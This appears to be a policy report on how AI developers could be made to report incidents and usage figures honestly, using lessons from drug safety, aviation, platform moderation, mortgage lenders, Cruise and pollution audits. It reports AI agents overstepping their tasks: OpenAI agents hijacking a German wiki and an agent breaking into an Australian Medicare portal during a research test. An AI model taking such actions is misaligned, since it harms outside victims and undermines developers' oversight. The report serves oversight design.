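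After the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding. Doctors were less likely to report bleeding from the main alternative, warfarin, because they had prescribed it for more than 50 years and expected some patients to bleed. A pilot version of Sentinel could count how many patients had started each drug as well as how many had bled, which let the FDA compare bleeding rates. In 2012, the agency concluded that new users of dabigatran did not seem to bleed more often than new users of warfarin. A larger FDA study of more than 134,000 Medicare patients found in 2014 that dabigatran caused less bleeding in the brain than warfarin but more major bleeding in the stomach and intestines.

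Health records can also provide faster warnings. Gailmard and colleagues point to the Vaccine Safety Datalink, in which analysts compare the number of events with the number they would expect and repeat the test as new data arrive. They have to require stronger evidence than they would for a single test, because 50 tests will probably produce an unusual result by chance.

Analysts usually need to know what to look for before they search records, and they learn this from individual reports. RADAR, a group of academics, investigated individual cases and discovered reactions to cancer treatments and blood thinners that clinical trials had missed. The FDA changed warning labels as a result. AI oversight would probably also need both individual reports and records. A user's complaint might reveal that an agent deletes files when it runs out of disk space, but only the developer's logs could show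 how often this happens.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1975 to spread such warnings. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which does not regulate airlines, took over the following year. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all report. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing a report, and sends the reporter a dated receipt.

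The receipt gives the reporter limited immunity. Suppose a pilot accidentally climbs 500 feet above her assigned altitude and files a report within ten days. If the FAA learns of the mistake from radar, it can still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and she can't use it if the FAA found her in violation during the previous five years.

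By 2023 NASA had received more than two million reports, averaging about 40,000 a year. Wei and Heim call the system the gold standard for voluntary reporting and credit it with revealing hazards that no other source had shown. The number of accidents it has prevented is harder to estimate, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades.

The number of reports doesn't measure how often pilots make mistakes, because it also depends on how many pilots know about the immunity. The immunity also affects which mistakes they report, since a pilot who thinks a controller noticed a mistake has more to gain from filing than one who is sure nobody did.

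The FAA knows how many flights take off, but dividing reports by flights would give reports per flight, not mistakes per flight. The reports can show only the minimum number of times a kind of mistake happened.

Copying the design has not always worked. The Federal Railroad Administration created a confidential system for reporting railway near misses and also chose NASA to run it. Only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim attribute part of the FAA's success to involving the industry early, and note that the agency runs some of its other voluntary programmes with trade unions. They doubt that AI companies would cooperate as readily, because the companies compete fiercely and few of their staff belong to unions.

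### Online platforms and a public database of decisions

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, social networks and other online platforms must publish regular reports on how they moderate content. When they remove or restrict something, they must also explain the decision to the affected user and send a copy of the explanation, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. If a platform hides a video for hate speech, for example, the record includes the type of content, the restriction, the ground for it and whether software made the decision.

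Reporting by online platforms produced far more data than reporting for cars, medicine or aviation. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci counted about 353 million records from the eight largest social media platforms in the first 100 days of reporting. They compared the records with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a substantial part of the data was inconsistent, most of all at X.

Drolsbach and Pröllochs analysed two months of the same database and found that TikTok reported over 350 times as many decisions per user as X. Stricter moderation is unlikely to explain so large a gap, though TikTok may well be stricter. Platforms can also count decisions differently. When closing an account with 500 posts, one might record a single decision and another 501. X reported making all its decisions without automation, which would be surprising for a network with so many users.

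The list of grounds also caused trouble, because one of the most common was that the content fell outside the "scope" of the platform's service. That category is too broad to show much about what the platform removed. If an AI authority included a category such as "other policy violation" in its reporting form, developers might put most of their safeguard flags there. The authority could reject any report that placed more than, say, 10 per cent of flags in the catch-all category.

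The transparency reports were hard to compare at first because companies chose their own formats. In November 2024 the Commission adopted standard templates, which platforms had to use for data from July 2025, and the first reports using them appeared in early 2026. Analysts can now compare the same figures across companies, but the templates came more than a year after the largest platforms began to report, so the early figures are of limited use for measuring trends. An AI authority could make its early data more useful by testing a template with a few developers before the reporting duty begins.

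Even identical templates leave the problem of recall, because the database contains only what platforms decided to restrict and can't show what they missed.

### Who should report, and to whom?

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, rail and healthcare, to see how AI reporting might work. They found that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability, since people who fear a fine will not volunteer their mistakes. Mandatory reports from companies usually go to a regulator that can punish them, but voluntary reports work better when they go to a body without that power, as NASA's experience suggests. A non-regulator may also be more willing to encourage reports, because a rise in incidents can make a regulator look as if it has failed.

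Some measured evidence supports mandatory reporting. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari on state laws that require companies to report data breaches. Consumer complaints about identity theft fell by about 10 per cent on average where companies had to report breaches to the state's attorney general. Many states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about breaches fell by about 13 per cent in states that closed this loophole. Complaints are an imperfect measure of crime, but the results suggest that a reporting duty can change companies' behaviour, and that a gap in a definition can undo part of the benefit.

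Voluntary reports can cover many events that a narrow reporting duty would miss. In one hospital study, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 per cent caused major harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, a law that covers only deaths and catastrophes will reveal very little about near misses.

Gailmard and colleagues compared 11 reporting systems and recommend requiring developers to report a short list of severe events while letting anyone voluntarily report lesser ones. They also recommend starting with narrow definitions and expanding them later, because a vague or very broad duty can overwhelm an agency with trivial reports. This reasoning is sensible for written incident reports, which somebody has to read, but it is a weaker argument against collecting counts, since a computer can add up a million minor failures without a person reading any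 of them.

Gailmard and colleagues also suggest shielding companies from punishment if they report promptly and have not been wilfully negligent. Pilots' immunity is an imperfect model for this, because a pilot reports her own mistake and risks her own career, while a developer might use immunity to keep selling a product it knows to be defective. It would be safer to give strong protection to employees and outside researchers, and to give companies only a lower fine for reporting early. Companies would still have some reason to keep fewer records, as Wei and Heim say firms sometimes do when they fear lawsuits, so the law would have to specify which logs companies must keep.

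The two papers also warn against creating too many separate systems. Twenty-two US federal agencies have at least 45 requirements to report cyber incidents, some of which overlap. Gailmard and colleagues would send reports of AI failures to existing agencies where possible, so the FDA would hear about a faulty medical device. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) similarly expect that regulators could address some of the risks under existing laws. But one fault in a general-purpose model could cause a wrong dose in a hospital and a wrong payment at a bank, and the agencies receiving the two reports would not see the connection. Agencies could link such reports by recording the exact model version in each one, much as NHTSA gives reports about the same crash a shared identifier.

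### Definitions, denominators and protection for AI reports

An AI authority could adapt NHTSA's 30-second rule to agents, for example by counting an incident if an agent had worked on the task within the previous hour, even if a person had taken over before the damage occurred. Otherwise a developer could reduce its incident count by making agents hand over to people whenever something started to go wrong. The definition should also specify how to count repeated failures, to avoid discrepancies like those between TikTok and X.

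Gailmard and colleagues list missing usage figures among the problems they leave unresolved. Developers could supply these figures more easily than most carmakers could supply mileage, at least for models they run on their own servers. But if a developer reports incidents by type of harm and use by industry, nobody can calculate how often its agents fail in hospitals. The return should therefore use the same categories for both figures and give the monitors' detection rate beside them.

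The authority should count protected voluntary reports separately from the incidents in a developer's logs. Suppose the logs show 30 incidents in each of two quarters, and employees send 10 confidential reports in the first and 50 in the second, after the authority advertises its protection for whistleblowers. If the authority added the two counts together, incidents would appear to have doubled from 40 to 80, and the developer would have a reason to discourage its staff from reporting. The authority should investigate all 50 reports but calculate the incident rate from the logs alone. If an investigation confirms an incident that the developer missed, the authority should require the developer to correct the figures it submitted.

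## How do AI developers' incentives to misreport differ from lenders'?

Lenders and AI developers can both benefit from misreporting, but a developer usually has more to gain or lose from each number, and fewer outsiders hold records that could contradict the number. Misreporting includes stating a false number, leaving out an incident, and choosing a definition or level of monitoring that makes a true number misleading. When a company leaves out an incident, it may be because the company never noticed the incident or because it gains from the omission.

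### When does misreporting pay?

Economists often treat the decision as a gamble, an approach that Gary Becker introduced in a 1968 paper on crime. A firm that cares only about money will misreport if:

gain > chance of detection × penalty + expected loss of reputation

Suppose a false figure would save a firm $5 million. The regulator has a 10 per cent chance of detecting it, and detection would cost the firm a $20 million penalty and $10 million in lost business. The expected cost is $3 million, so the firm would profit from misreporting. Doubling the penalty would only bring the firm to break-even, but raising the chance of detection to 25 per cent with the original penalty would increase the expected cost to $7.5 million.

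If the return is confidential, customers and investors may never learn that the regulator caught the firm misreporting, so its reputation will suffer less. The formula also leaves out people who tell the truth because they think they should, so it probably overstates how often firms cheat. It is more useful for showing where the temptation to cheat is strongest.

In 1994, Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell extended this kind of model to people and firms that can report their own violations. Suppose a violation carries a $10 million fine and a 20 per cent chance of detection, so a firm that hides one pays $2 million on average. If the authority charges a firm that confesses slightly less than $2 million, the firm will confess. It still has almost as much reason to avoid the violation, and the authority saves the cost of an investigation.

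The state AI laws do not fine a developer merely for having an incident, which fits this advice. But an honest report can still have other consequences, such as lawyers' fees, follow-up questions and perhaps a lawsuit. With a maximum penalty of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of detection, hiding an incident would cost $100,000 on average, plus any loss of reputation. An honest report could easily cost more.

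### Who else holds a record?

Few of an AI developer's figures are recorded in as many places as a mortgage is. The borrower keeps the contract, the county land registry records the lender's claim on the house, and credit bureaus list the debt. An investor that buys the loan also receives its details.

| Figure | Who else has a record |
|---|---|
| Amount of a mortgage | Borrower, land registry, credit bureaus, any investor that bought the loan |
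| Mortgage applicant's ethnicity | The applicant |
| Tokens sold to a business | The customer, and the cloud company if it hosts the model |
| An agent's break-in at another organisation | The victim, if it notices |
| Length of unattended runs inside the developer | Nobody outside |
| Share of violations that a filter misses | Nobody, and the developer knows only if it measures |

Some of a lender's figures are as hard to check as a developer's. If a lender misstates an applicant's ethnicity, no other record contradicts it, as several would for a misstated loan amount. The applicant would know the entry was wrong but will probably never look at the register. The CFPB's cases against Bank of America and Freedom Mortgage both began with false demographic data.

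### Lenders that filed false data

Bank of America took about three-quarters of its mortgage applications by phone between 2016 and 2020. Loan officers had to ask for each applicant's race, ethnicity and sex, and could record "information not provided" only if the applicant declined to answer. Many officers recorded it without asking. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023) shows how closely the rate followed the bank's own monitoring:

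| Date | Monthly checks on branch loan officers | Applications with "information not provided" |
|---|---|---|
| July 2013 | Starting | 13% |
| Early 2016 | In place | 6% |
| About a year after the checks ended | None | 9% |
| Start of 2020 | None | 17% |

When the bank stopped the checks in 2016, they were still showing that some officers had rates three or four times the average for their part of the business. In 2020 one customer's complaint prompted a review, which found 113 officers who had recorded every applicant over three months as refusing to answer. The bank later found roughly 290 more, told the government about the problem and restarted the checks, and the rate quickly fell.

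The CFPB does not say why the bank had stopped checking. The loan officers probably gained little more than shorter phone calls, and the bank may only have wanted to save effort. But the bank had reason to know from its own figures that the checks worked, and for several years it sent the government less accurate data than it could have.

Bank of America paid $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, and the CFPB ended the order in June 2025 after the bank had met its terms. The penalty equaled about an hour of the bank's 2023 revenue, which was about $99 billion, so small fines are not unique to AI laws.

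From 2014 to 2017, Freedom Mortgage's software had a "hard stop" that pressed loan officers to enter each applicant's race and ethnicity, HousingWire reports. Managers or colleagues told some of them to choose "non-Hispanic white" whenever an applicant had not answered. According to American Banker's *CFPB fines Freedom Mortgage $1.75M for HMDA violations*, more than 80 officers in seven call centres did so. In 300 cases, officers entered it even though the applicant had given a different answer. The CFPB concluded in 2019 that much of the misreporting was intentional.

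Freedom filed inaccurate data again while the 2019 order was in force. According to the CFPB, examiners found 51 errors in 159 files from its 2020 register, and the company had to correct more than 174,000 entries across 35 columns. The errors affected nearly a fifth of its applications. This time the CFPB blamed systemic compliance problems, so carelessness may explain the errors. In June 2024 a court ordered Freedom to pay $3.95 million, or about $23 for each wrong entry (CFPB, *Freedom Mortgage Corporation*).

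If an AI return required an industry for every customer and rejected "unknown", the developer's staff would have the same reason to guess as Freedom's staff had under its hard stop, and the return would look more complete than an honest one.

### False statements about mortgages that outsiders could check

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and described the loans to investors. Much more money was at stake than in the CFPB's cases, and many of the descriptions were false.

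*Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries* (Piskorski, Seru and Witkin, 2015) found false information about the borrower's housing equity in 7 to 14 per cent of loans. These loans defaulted 70 per cent more often than similar ones. *Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?* (Griffin and Maturana, 2016) found that about 48 per cent of loans had at least one of three signs of misrepresentation: a second mortgage that the seller had not disclosed, a false claim that the owner lived in the house, or an inflated valuation. The second figure is higher partly because that paper looked for more kinds of misrepresentation.

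In two-thirds of the cases with an undisclosed second mortgage, the same lender had issued both loans, so its own files showed the second debt. Other records of the debt often existed too. Researchers used these records to find the discrepancies years later, but the records had not prevented the sales. A matching record deters misreporting only if someone is likely to compare it with the report in time.

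The Atlanta Fed's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013) responded to an early version of Piskorski and colleagues' paper. It argued that any deception had little or no effect on investors' decisions, and so probably did not play a significant role in the crisis. That argument does not settle how many of the descriptions were false.

Borrowers sometimes deceive lenders. Elul, Payne and Tilson (2023), in *Owner‐occupancy fraud and mortgage performance*, found that borrowers who falsely claimed they would live in the house remained common after the crisis, including among loans that banks kept. An AI developer has a similar problem when a customer describes its business inaccurately, and the developer should not face the same penalty for repeating the customer's error as for deliberately misreporting.

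### Why a developer might want a different number

A lender that reports 5,000 rows of data gains little by misreporting one. A frontier developer would report far fewer numbers, and one of them could delay the release of a model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that policymakers may use such data to decide whether to require a minimum level of human involvement in AI research. Any such minimum would give developers slightly below it a reason to report that they meet it.

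Suppose a rule requires experts to review at least half of all major changes to a developer's training code. The developer made 1,000 major changes last quarter and experts reviewed 470, or 47 per cent. If a manager reclassifies 60 of the unreviewed changes as minor, the share becomes 470 out of 940, or 50 per cent. The developer then meets the requirement without inventing any numbers, and each of the 60 decisions may be defensible by itself.

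Investors tend to reward high usage and rapid automation, while a regulator may respond to the same figures by imposing new duties. ChatGPT's search feature, for example, became subject to heavier EU rules partly because so many people used it. A developer may therefore want to show investors a high figure and the regulator a low one. It could do both truthfully by counting tokens for investors and tasks for the regulator.

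If regulators and investors received the same figure under the same definition, the pressure to look safe and the pressure to look impressive would partly cancel out. A developer that understated automation to its regulator would also look less impressive to investors. This would help most with figures on usage and automation. Investors seldom ask how many violations a filter misses, so developers would mostly have an incentive to make that figure look safe.

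Choosing what counts as an incident can matter as much as choosing a unit. In spring 2026 OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki. OpenAI officials knew about it but did not disclose it, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, which relays a Reuters report. The company later said that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. That judgement may have been sincere, but the company was applying its own criteria to its own agents, and outsiders could dispute the result only after journalists had found the wiki.

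OpenAI has since published a procedure, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (16 September 2026), for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models behave in unintended ways. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* explains that any employee can flag a case and that OpenAI's safety teams then decide whether to publish it. The company cautioned that its first six reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs. The framework makes disclosure decisions more predictable, but OpenAI still decides what to disclose.

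### Choosing how hard to look

Kaplow and Shavell's model assumes that a firm knows when it has broken a rule. A developer can avoid knowing by monitoring less, as in the earlier example of the firm whose filter caught only one violation in ten. Suppose 100 incidents will occur next year whichever monitoring system a developer buys:

| | Thorough monitoring | Cheap monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the system | $5 million | $1 million |
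| Incidents found | 80 | 10 |
| Cost of reporting them, at $500,000 each | $40 million | $5 million |
| Cost to the developer of missed incidents, at $300,000 each | $6 million | $27 million |
| Total | $51 million | $33 million |

Cheap monitoring costs the developer less in total, mainly because finding an incident is expensive. If lighter procedures and legal protection reduced the cost of each honest report to $100,000, the total would be $19 million with thorough monitoring and $29 million with cheap monitoring. The developer would then choose thorough monitoring, even with no change in fines.

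A developer's incentive to detect incidents also depends on who is harmed. If an agent deletes the developer's own research, the developer bears the loss and has a good reason to watch for such failures. If the agent breaks into a stranger's server, the stranger suffers most of the harm. Developers will therefore probably monitor most carefully for failures that hurt themselves, and their counts of other failures deserve more suspicion.

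Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to publish details of internal governance could discourage companies from examining their own practices closely.

Under-monitoring is also hard to punish, because a company that reports every incident it found has told the truth, even if it did little to look for others. Bank of America was easier to punish because Regulation C required its loan officers to ask a specific question, and they had not asked it. An AI developer would have no equivalent duty unless the law specified what it must monitor.

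### Thirteen minutes of revenue

A developer with revenue of $40 billion a year would take in enough to cover California's maximum penalty of $1 million in about 13 minutes, and New York's $3 million for a repeat violation in about 39 minutes. The EU's maximum, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, would equal about 11 days of revenue.

The comparison with revenue gives a sense of scale, but deterrence depends on what the developer stands to gain. Suppose a new model will add $2 billion a year to profit, and an honest figure would make a regulator delay it for four weeks. If the developer never recovers the lost sales, the delay costs about $154 million. The developer would then need to expect at least this much loss from exposure before honesty paid:

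| Chance of detection | Total loss needed to deter | Share that a $1 million fine supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $154 million | 0.6% |
| 50% | $308 million | 0.3% |
| 10% | $1.54 billion | 0.06% |

Even if detection were certain, the state would need to prove 154 separate violations for the penalties to match the gain. A single EU fine at the maximum, $1.2 billion for this developer, would outweigh the gain if the chance of detection exceeded 13 per cent and the Commission imposed the full amount.

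In the United States, most of the deterrence would have to come from other laws. According to CNA, public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its systems, and the Justice Department could use laws on fraud, securities and computer crime.

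None of these was written for periodic returns. The four-day rule does not apply to a developer whose shares are not publicly traded, and a confidential return to a state office is not a claim to consumers. Lying to a federal agency is a crime, but a return to Cal OES would not normally count as a federal matter. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith, but a false token count might not be covered.

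Much of the deterrent against misreporting would therefore have to come from the risk of lost business and delayed approvals. A hospital group might cancel its contract with a developer that had lied about its failure rate, and a regulator might stop accepting the developer's word. Neither would happen unless someone discovered the lie, and the hospital group would also have to hear about it.

### A false report from Cruise

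On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

Cruise omitted the dragging even though more than 100 of its employees knew about it before the company met officials the next day, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not conclude that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive them. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

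Cruise paid $500,000 in that case and $1.5 million to NHTSA. The other consequences were far more expensive. Three weeks after the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying the company had misrepresented the cars' safety. Cruise's chief executive resigned and the company cut about 900 jobs. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Cost and competition contributed to that decision, so the false report didn't cause all of the loss.

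A frontier developer has no equivalent permit to lose in California, New York or Illinois, but the EU's AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would let the US Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a false report would not by itself meet that test.

Cruise also had less control over the evidence than an AI developer would have over its internal logs. The crash happened on a public street and injured someone who could testify. California's motor vehicle department said it learned about the dragging from another agency. It also said Cruise had not shown it the full video, which Cruise disputed. No passer-by or second agency could have exposed a similar omission about an agent running on a company's own servers.

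### A late report from OpenAI

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the sequence, in Australian time, from documents that the government tabled in parliament:

| Date | Event |
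|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident after a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tips at Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
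| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have been told |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the US date of the agent's break-in. OpenAI may not have known about the break-in for up to 54 days, but it then knew for at least another 29 days without telling the agency. It attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

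Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he also said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

Nothing in the published account shows that OpenAI told the agency anything false. OpenAI reported late but described the break-in, whereas Cruise reported promptly and left out the most important fact. A tighter deadline would have helped the Australians, but it would not have fixed Cruise's omission, since Cruise's first report was already due within a day. A harsher penalty for false statements would have addressed that omission but would not have helped the Australians.

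A late report is also more likely than a false one to have an innocent explanation. A company that sends a warning before it understands the incident may name the wrong victim or reveal an unfixed weakness. Under its own framework, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need minor investigation within 12, but Gulf News notes that there is no timetable for complex cases. According to Tom's Hardware, cases that affect outsiders are handled as complex ones, so there is no timetable for the cases that somebody else is waiting to hear about. But the framework covers publication, and a company could warn a victim privately much sooner.

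The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* mentions that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, like OpenAI, reported incidents months after they happened.

California's law would probably not have required a report of the Medicare incident, because nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the accounts describe an agent that got past the portal's defences rather than one that deceived OpenAI. If a law did cover such cases, it could require developers to report the dates when each incident happened, when they found it and when they told the victim. The time between the incident and its discovery would help reveal weak monitoring, and the time between discovery and telling the victim would reveal slow disclosure.

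### Are the incentives to mislead weak?

Charnock and colleagues argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because published frameworks and reports form a written record that regulators can use if a claim later proves incomplete or false. They also admit that reports on internal models are hard to verify, and that a developer could understate a risk if no outsider can check.

A written record makes a lie easier to prove once someone has found the truth, as in Cruise's case, but it does little to help anyone find the truth. Bank of America filed false mortgage data for years, even though mortgage registers are written records that a person at each lender certifies. In the formula, a record mostly raises the penalty for being caught, while the chance of detection stays low.

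The argument is stronger for a lie that a developer must repeat than for a single omitted incident. Suppose the true share of research that AI leads rises from 20 to 50 per cent over a year, and a developer reports 20 per cent every quarter. The gap grows to 30 points, and more employees see internal figures that contradict the reports. One of them may talk to a journalist or the regulator.

The Medicare case also gives Charnock and colleagues some support. OpenAI told the Australian government about the break-in, which the government had not noticed. A company that cared only about the fine would have had little reason to do so. But outside researchers had been uncovering other incidents, and CNA reports that OpenAI acknowledged some of them only after third parties had published them. The Medicare break-in was therefore more likely to be exposed than it would have been through government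 monitoring alone.

Their view is most persuasive about outright lies at companies with many employees and a reputation to protect. It is much weaker for flattering definitions, slow notices and limited monitoring. Those methods leave a written record that is accurate in what it includes, so there may be no lie to find later.

### Reporting too much

Penalties can also produce too many reports. Banks must tell the government about transactions that may involve money laundering. In a model by the economist Előd Takáts, when the fine for missing one is too high, banks protect themselves by reporting transactions they do not find very suspicious, and investigators can no longer tell which reports matter. He called this "crying wolf" and found that US evidence was consistent with it.

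The same could happen with AI incidents. Suppose a developer's monitors flag 10,000 events a year, of which 100 are serious, and the authority has enough staff to investigate 200:

| | Developer sends its 200 most worrying events | Developer sends all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious events among the reports | 80 | 100 |
| Reports the authority can investigate | 200 | 200 |
| Serious events it can expect to examine | 80 | 2, if it picks at random |

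The second developer hid nothing because it sent everything, but the authority learns much less from it than from the first. A developer with something to hide may even want to send everything, because it can later point out that its file included the serious event.

Takáts recommended lowering fines for missed reports and charging banks a fee for each report they file. The fee would discourage banks from reporting trivial cases. AI developers still seem more likely to report too few incidents than too many, so charging them a fee would be risky. They could instead rank their reports by severity, so that the authority knows which to read first.

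One argument against raising every penalty at once is that developers may report so many minor incidents that regulators overlook serious ones. Large fines make sense for false figures and destroyed records, because an honest developer can avoid them without filing anything extra. A large fine for failing to report a borderline incident would mainly lead developers to report every borderline incident.

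## How could a regulator check the numbers and act on them?

A large fine for false figures deters a developer only if someone can discover that they are false. The mildest check is to have an executive sign the return, and the most intrusive is to have an outside evaluator work inside the company. More intrusive checks find more, but they also cost more and expose more secrets. It therefore makes sense to use the cheap checks on every return and keep the others for figures that matter most or look wrong.

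### Signatures and whistleblowers

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of an American public company must certify its financial reports. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. An AI law could require a similar signature on each return, which would give a named person a reason to ask where the numbers came from before signing. The signature is a weak check by itself, as Bank of America's certified mortgage registers showed.

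Anyone who knows that a certified figure is false probably works for the company. California's SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees who tell the authorities about a violation of the act or a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A billing engineer who noticed that the token total left out a large customer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A law requiring developers to report deployment metrics should protect everyone who handles those metrics.

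Employees also need to know which disclosures are safe. OpenAI fired three people in autumn 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account. A legal channel to the regulator would have made clear in advance what staff could disclose and to whom.

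Rewarding whistleblowers might help too. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases. At the top rate, California's maximum penalty of $1 million would yield $300,000, which may be much less than a senior researcher's shares in the company are worth.

### Comparing tokens with revenue

A regulator can compare a token total with revenue, which financial auditors and tax authorities also examine. Suppose a developer earned $1 billion last quarter from customers who pay by the token, at an average of $5 per million tokens:

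$1 billion ÷ $5 per million tokens = 200 million × 1 million tokens = 200 trillion tokens

A reported total of 190 trillion tokens would look reasonable, but a total of 90 trillion would need an explanation. The average price is the weak point of this check because output tokens cost more than input tokens, cached tokens cost less, and large customers negotiate discounts.

| Average price per million tokens | Tokens implied by $1 billion |
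|---|---|
| $4 | 250 trillion |
| $5 | 200 trillion |
| $8 | 125 trillion |

If the regulator knew only that the average price was between $4 and $8, it would question a report of 90 trillion tokens but not one of 150 trillion, even if the true total was 200 trillion. Asking for each model's tokens and revenue would narrow the range, because the developer publishes a list price for each model.

The comparison doesn't work when usage isn't billed by the token. Subscribers pay the same fee whether they send three messages or 3,000, and a developer's own agents bring in no revenue. For internal use, the regulator could look at cloud bills or electricity use, though these give only a loose upper limit on the number of tokens.

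The regulator could also ask 20 customers for their invoices and look for matching entries in the developer's accounts. It should find some of those customers itself, for example in government procurement records, because a developer that wanted to hide a customer would leave it off any list it supplied.

### Sampling the log

Some figures, such as the share of changes to training code that an expert reviewed, have no outside record. To check one, examiners can randomly sample records from the developer's log and compare each with the saved evidence, much as bank examiners sample loan files. If a change is logged as reviewed by an expert, they look for the reviewer's comments.

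Suppose they check 300 records and find no errors. If 1 per cent of the log were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct records in a row would be:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05, or 5 per cent

The examiners can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. Other samples give these upper limits, at the same level of confidence:

| Records checked | No errors found | One error found |
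|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

All of these limits hold only if the log is complete. If agents made 10,000 major changes and the developer left the 500 most embarrassing ones out of the log, every record in the sample could still be correct. To find omissions, examiners have to start from events they know about and look for them in the log. They could compare two saved versions of the training code, pick 300 differences and search the log for the entry that explains each one. To check the records of customers' use, the regulator could send 300 harmless requests from ordinary accounts and later confirm that the log contains them all. Missing incidents are harder to find, because an incident that nobody recorded may have left no other trace.

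Examiners should sample rare but important records separately. If 1 per cent of the log concerned unreleased models, a random sample of 300 records would include only about three on that subject.

Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use and finds that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products, assuming the company cooperates. Examiners therefore need at least some evidence that doesn't come from the developer's own software, such as test requests they send themselves.

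### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

An auditor can check more than an examiner with a sample can, by reading the code that counts a "task" and interviewing the people who maintain it. Bodkin and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, from limited to very high. From the second level up, auditors have months of deep access and can interview staff.

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and OpenAI proposed a similar federal requirement in June 2026. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that the audits OpenAI proposed would test whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether its public report is complete or its redactions are justified. A developer could pass such an audit even if its return left out half the incidents. The law would have to require auditors to check the return itself.

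An auditor also needs a reason to be honest about the client. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution board to test a different arrangement at 473 factories over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made several changes at once:

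- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee.
- Technical staff repeated a random fifth of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59 per cent did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Some auditors worked in both groups and were more honest in the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. The factories responded by cutting emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the factories that had polluted most.

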